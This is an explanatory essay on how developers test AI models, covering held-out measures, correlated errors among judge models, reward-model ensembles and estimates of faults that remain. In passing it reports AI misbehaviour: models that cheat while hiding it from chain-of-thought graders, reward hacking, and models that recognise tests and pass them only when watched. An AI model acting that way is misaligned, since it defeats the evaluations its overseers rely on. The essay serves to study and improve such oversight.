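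Better still, they can try each idea several times on small models and use the large run for the best one. If an idea produces an aligned model 80% of the time, a pass on the final test raises the chance that the model is aligned to 97%. This plan uses the test mainly to learn which training methods work, and only at the end to judge a model. However, part of the best idea's success on small models will be luck, and it may fail on a large one.

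### The cost of keeping a measure back

A measure that the developer keeps for testing cannot improve the model. For example, if the developer keeps all the collar data for testing, the cow detector goes on learning from labels that miss cows lying down. Training on collar data could teach the detector to recognise these cows, but it would also learn the collars' errors, which a test based on collars would not reveal.

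A compromise is to train on collar data from some farms and test on data from others. This shows whether what the model learned about lying cows holds on new farms. Finding errors in the collars themselves still requires another measure, such as observations by a person walking through a few of the fields.

Looking at the test during training also weakens it as evidence, as reusing any test set does. A developer who sees a bad score and changes the training in response is doing by hand what a penalty does automatically. Suppose the developer applies the earlier alignment test to 20 checkpoints of one model and releases the first that passes. If the results were independent, a misaligned model would pass at least once 88% of the time and an aligned one almost always. The likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to 1.1, and the chance that the released model is aligned would be 11%. Results from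 the same run resemble each other, so in practice the test would still be weakened, but by less.

A few early checks do less harm if the developer decides beforehand to use them only for stopping a run. The developer can then discard a model that fails at an early checkpoint and save the cost of the rest of its training. The test may also be harder to cheat at that stage. Adjusting the training and resuming the same run would turn the check into a training signal.

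A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, can reveal cheating that the answer hides, so many developers try to keep it out of training. Under the September 2026 guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, automated graders used in training should not see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A grader that rewarded innocent-looking reasoning could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts while still cheating.

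Such a rule can be broken by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that graders scored the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well the reasoning revealed misbehaviour, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic reported a similar error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that this error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models. A developer who uses a measure as a test should check the training records to make sure it was not used in training, as they would check for contamination.

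Even a measure that stays out of training can lose some of its value. A small 2026 study found that training on one measure sometimes weakened others that the researchers had kept for testing.

### Estimating the effects on small models

Whether to train on a measure depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio under each plan, and the developer usually knows neither. Small training runs can give rough estimates. The developer might train 20 small models with the measure in the objective and 20 without it, then have experts judge all 40 by another method. If the experts approve of 8 models in the first group and 2 in the second, the estimated base rates are 40% and 10%. The difference of 30 percentage points has a standard error of about 13 points, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

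The likelihood ratio is harder to estimate because the developer needs to know how often good and bad models pass, and the second group contains only two good ones. More small runs would help, but they would not show whether a larger model could pass in ways that the small ones did not. The experts' judgements also have to be closer to the goal than the measure under study. Otherwise, the experiment may favour training on the measure only because the experts' judgements contain the same errors as the measure.

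Cost often limits which measures a developer can train on. Reinforcement learning may need hundreds of thousands of scores, which an automatic measure can supply and a panel of experts can't. It is also usually harder for a model to score well with experts without meeting the goal. For most developers it therefore makes sense to train on the cheap measures, watch for overoptimisation, and reserve the experts for the final test. The case for moving an expensive measure into training is strongest when it keeps revealing the same fault and the developer has another good measure to test with instead.

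## Checking whether different measures fail on the same cases

A developer who keeps several measures for testing hopes that each will catch what the others miss. If three measures each miss 20% of a model's failures, and their misses are independent, only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of the failures are missed by all three.

Now suppose that 10% of failures are invisible to all three checks. Each check can still miss 20% overall, by also missing one ninth of the visible failures. The share that all three miss is then

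$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101$$

or 10.1%, almost 13 times as many. A developer who tests the checks one at a time will see no difference between the two cases, and more checks with the same blind spot can't bring the figure below 10%. For the cow detector, the blind spot could be cows lying down, if all three checks rely on the same annotators. It could also be a shortcut that works in every collection of photographs the developer has.

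### How correlated errors limit an average

Developers often average the scores from several measures, such as a panel of judge models. Suppose that each of $k$ measures has an error with variance $s^2$, and that any two errors have correlation $r$. The sum of the errors has variance $ks^2 + k(k-1)rs^2$, and dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{s^2\left(1 + (k-1)r\right)}{k}$$

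As $k$ grows, the variance of the average falls towards $rs^2$, not zero. The average is as precise as an average of $k/(1+(k-1)r)$ independent measures, and this effective number can't exceed $1/r$. The same correction applies to near-duplicate requirements.

| Measures | Variance if $r = 0$ | Variance if $r = 0.4$ | Variance if $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
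| 9 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

Averaging also does not remove a shared bias. If every judge scores long answers half a point too high, the average will be half a point too high as well. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows this effect in language models' rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same question, with error correlations between 0.70 and 0.95. Even at 0.70, averaging any number of repeated answers helps no more than averaging about 1.4 independent ones.

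### Shared mistakes across language models

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

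Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But shared errors are a problem for a developer who uses one model to check another, whatever causes them. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and designs.

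These shared errors distort scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because any mistake they shared with the key counted as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of nine judges from seven model families is equivalent to. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6.

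All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates on items of similar difficulty, the majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine real judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

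A third of the items came from those that people disagreed on most, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers. But people were more independent of each other than the models were. By the same measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on Kohli's three data sets, more than any number of these models could reach.

Other studies also find that panels are worth much less than their size:

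- In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, even when they were unanimous.
- In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, which makes the three worth about 1.2. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

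A panel can still do better than any of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best may reasonably prefer a panel, but shouldn't treat nine matching votes as nine independent pieces of evidence.

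### Judges that give higher scores to similar models

Many leaderboards leave the judge model out of the ranking so that it can't favour its own answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also give higher scores to other models that make mistakes similar to their own, so leaving the judge out is not enough.

Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

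$$\kappa = \frac{c_{observed} - c_{chance}}{1 - c_{chance}}$$

For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, not just their chosen answers.

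Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges' scores correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble a capable judge and also deserve high scores. After they allowed for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

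In one case, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, although the model's multiple-choice accuracy was 41%. For a larger Llama model, the figures were 67% and 51%. The judge therefore overestimated both models' accuracy and ranked them in the wrong order.

The experiment does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. The researchers also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, human reviewers and other models may simultaneously become less able to catch the same errors.

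### Reward-model ensembles

A group of measures is more likely to fail under overoptimisation, because training searches for outputs that all of them score too highly. Researchers have studied this with ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, adapted the experiment of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ and average $\bar{R}$, the penalised score is

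$$\bar{R} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one answer gets scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and another gets 2.5 from every reward model. The average is higher for the first answer (3 against 2.5). Its lowest score is only 2, however, and its penalised score is 1 if $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the other two methods choose the second answer.

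When Coste and colleagues selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither the lowest score nor the penalised score led to overoptimisation. The simple average led to overoptimisation when they made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people. In reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimisation also required a small penalty on the model's divergence from its starting point. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which removed much of the improvement.

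These methods work only if at least one reward model gives the bad answer a low score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the wrong labels were random, so the reward models did not learn any consistent mistake from them, but they might learn one from people's preferences.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pre-trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary withheld data. But when two reward models with different pre-training scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

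On a summarisation task, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those from before optimisation:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pre-training | 87.3% |
| Five with different pre-training | 90.0% |

The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a judge that had not been trained on those data, they found more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

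They also found faults that no ensemble removed. A chatbot trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. On one task, summaries doubled in length. On another, which rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble gave these changes high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

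In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that training on the average of $n$ reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws and are right on average. The second assumption fails if every reward model learns to favour lists, and the paper leaves such systematic biases to future work.

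### Why agreement between judges can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each judge's error into a part $c$ that all the judges share and a part $u$ of its own. If these parts are independent, then for $J$ judges

$$Var(average\ error) = Var(c) + \frac{Var(u)}{J} \qquad\qquad E[disagreement] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,Var(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for the same answer. The shared part does not affect disagreement at all. The table compares two invented panels of five judges, in which every judge's error has a variance of 1. Its last row gives Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on how much the panel overrates the best of 1,000 answers on average, $\sqrt{2v\ln 1000}$, where $v$ is the variance of the average error. The limit assumes normal errors and no constant bias.

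| | Mostly shared errors | Separate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared part | 0.8 | 0 |
| Variance of each judge's own part | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average disagreement | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Variance of the average error | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Limit on overrating the best of 1,000 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

The panel that disagrees more is the better one. A developer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would choose the wrong panel.

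No analysis of the scores alone can reveal a bias that all the judges share. If every judge adds two points for a confident tone, the scores are the same as those accurate judges would give if a confident tone really made answers two points better. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs evidence of quality from outside the panel of judges, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor.

The anchor also makes errors. If these are independent of the judges' errors, they look like an error that all the judges share, and the panel seems worse than it is. Afrin and Shihab show that using two anchors with independent errors can remove this effect. If the anchor makes the same mistake as the judges, the mistake cancels in the comparison and the panel seems better than it is. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checking program and a separate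 judge, rather than two closely related language models.

### Tests that a model recognises as tests

Even checks that differ in every other way may miss the same failure, because they are all tests. For example, the new environments in OpenAI and Apollo Research's 2025 study of covert actions could reveal that a habit was limited to the training environments, but not that a model showed it only when it recognised a test.

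*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified a test 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, so someone who counted only these remarks would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer.

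Models' internal activity also shows signs that they recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers applied to the internal activity of six open-weight models. For every model, the best classifier ranked a test prompt above an ordinary one in more than 70% of pairs. The activity therefore contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but this result doesn't show that the information changes what the model does. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier study found Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood the exact purpose of an alignment test.

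Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments that artificially raised or lowered models' awareness of tests, and the effect on safety-related behaviour varied in both size and direction. But when recognition does improve behaviour, it affects many tests at once.

Consider again the ten weak tests from the previous section, each of which 90% of aligned and 45% of misaligned models pass. Suppose that their errors are no longer independent, because a fifth of misaligned models recognise every test and pass as often as aligned models do, while the rest pass each test about 34% of the time. Each test still passes 45% of misaligned models. But almost all the misaligned models that pass all ten now come from the fifth that recognise tests, so the combined likelihood ratio is

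$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.2 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.8 \times 0.3375^{10}} \approx 5$$

instead of 1,024. With a base rate of 1%, the chance that a model passing all ten is aligned falls from 91% to about 5%, and further tests of the same kind will barely raise it. The developer needs evidence from cases that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, such as real requests that the developer runs again, or from records of what the model did in use.

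### Estimating the overlap with planted failures

A developer can measure how far checks overlap by running them on failures that they already know about:

1. Collect outputs with known faults of many kinds, and a similar number of sound outputs.
2. Run every check on all of them, without revealing which are faulty.
3. Record which checks catch each fault, and how often each check rejects a sound output.
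4. Count the faults that each combination of checks misses, and compare this with the number expected from independent checks.

Suppose a developer plants 100 faults, such as false claims and missing warnings, in a chatbot's answers. Two judge models and a group of experts who look up the facts then check the answers. Each of these three checks misses 20 faults. The results below are invented.

| Checks used together | Faults they all miss | Expected if independent |
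|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 15 | 4 |
| First judge and experts | 6 | 4 |
| Second judge and experts | 5 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 0.8 |

The checks look equally good alone, but adding the second judge to the first reduces the missed faults only from 20 to 15, while adding the experts reduces them to 6. If the developer can run two checks, they should use the experts and either judge. The sound outputs matter because a check that rejects everything would catch every planted fault.

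Each planted fault is one that somebody anticipated, so the table probably understates how much the measures' failures overlap on unexpected faults. People who did not design the checks should choose some of the planted faults, and others should come from failures in real use.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Planted faults show how the checks overlap, but not how many real faults the checks have missed. Capture-recapture can estimate that number. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Software engineers have used it too, and *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites a review of ten years of research on its use in software inspections.

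Suppose one check finds 40 real faults in a model's outputs, a second check finds 30, and 24 of the faults appear on both lists. The second check found 24 of the 40 faults on the first list, or 60%. If the checks are independent and no fault is harder to find than another, the second check should also have found 60% of all the faults. Its 30 faults are then 60% of the total $N$:

$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

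The two lists together contain $40 + 30 - 24 = 46$ different faults, so an estimated 4 are on neither list. Even under these assumptions, the estimate of 50 has a standard error of about 3.

The estimate is too low if there are faults that neither check can detect. Suppose there are 70 faults, 20 of which neither check can detect. The first check finds 80% of the other 50 and the second finds 60%, so they again find 40 and 30 faults, with 24 in common. The developer would still estimate that 4 faults remain, when the true number is 24. The estimate is also too low, though by less, when some faults are easier than others for both checks to find. If the checks tend to find different faults, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high.

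A third list from an unrelated source can expose the blind spot. Suppose users later report 20 faults. If the total is 50, the checks have already found 92% of them, so about 18 of the 20 should be on the developer's lists. If the total is 70, only about 13 should be. If the total were 50 and the reports were a random sample of faults, there would be less than a one in a thousand chance that 13 or fewer were on the lists. Users mostly report faults that are easy to notice, which the checks probably find more easily too, so a high overlap is weaker evidence than a low one.

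### Where to look for independence

Asking the same judge again with a new prompt adds little independent evidence. In *SynthAVE*, the errors of judges from the same family had an average correlation of 0.53. The sources of independence below are listed from weakest to strongest, though the order is partly a matter of judgement because the studies used different tasks.

| What the developer changes | Example | What the checks may still share |
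|---|---|---|
| The data | Preferences from different people | Errors from the same base model |
| The base model | A judge from another company | Similar training text and methods |
| The kind of evidence | Location collars, or running a program | The choice of test cases, and being tests |
| From tests to real outcomes | A vet's records, or faults that users report | Whatever nobody notices or records |

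Reward models trained on different preference data can still fail on the same cases if they start from similar base models. Eisenstein and colleagues discuss an earlier project that trained two reward models on separate preference data, then used one to train a chatbot and the other to measure the result. They think the comparison may have understated reward hacking because both reward models started from base models with the same pre-training data.

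Changing the base model helps more. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges from different families was 0.34, which raises the limit on a panel's worth from 1.9 independent judges to 2.9. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

A different kind of evidence, such as data from the collars, can fail for different reasons. Real outcomes are even more independent, because they don't rely on the developer's idea of what to test or on the model failing to recognise a test. However, they arrive late, sometimes only after the harm, and they have other causes, so a cow can fall ill even if the detector worked perfectly.

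A rough measure can add more information than another precise one if its errors are unrelated to those of the existing measures. Five judges from different families, whose errors have a correlation of 0.34, provide as much information as 2.1 independent judges, and a sixth raises this to 2.2. Adding a measure with four times a judge's error variance, but errors unrelated to the judges', would instead raise it to almost 2.4 if the developer weighted the measure by its precision.
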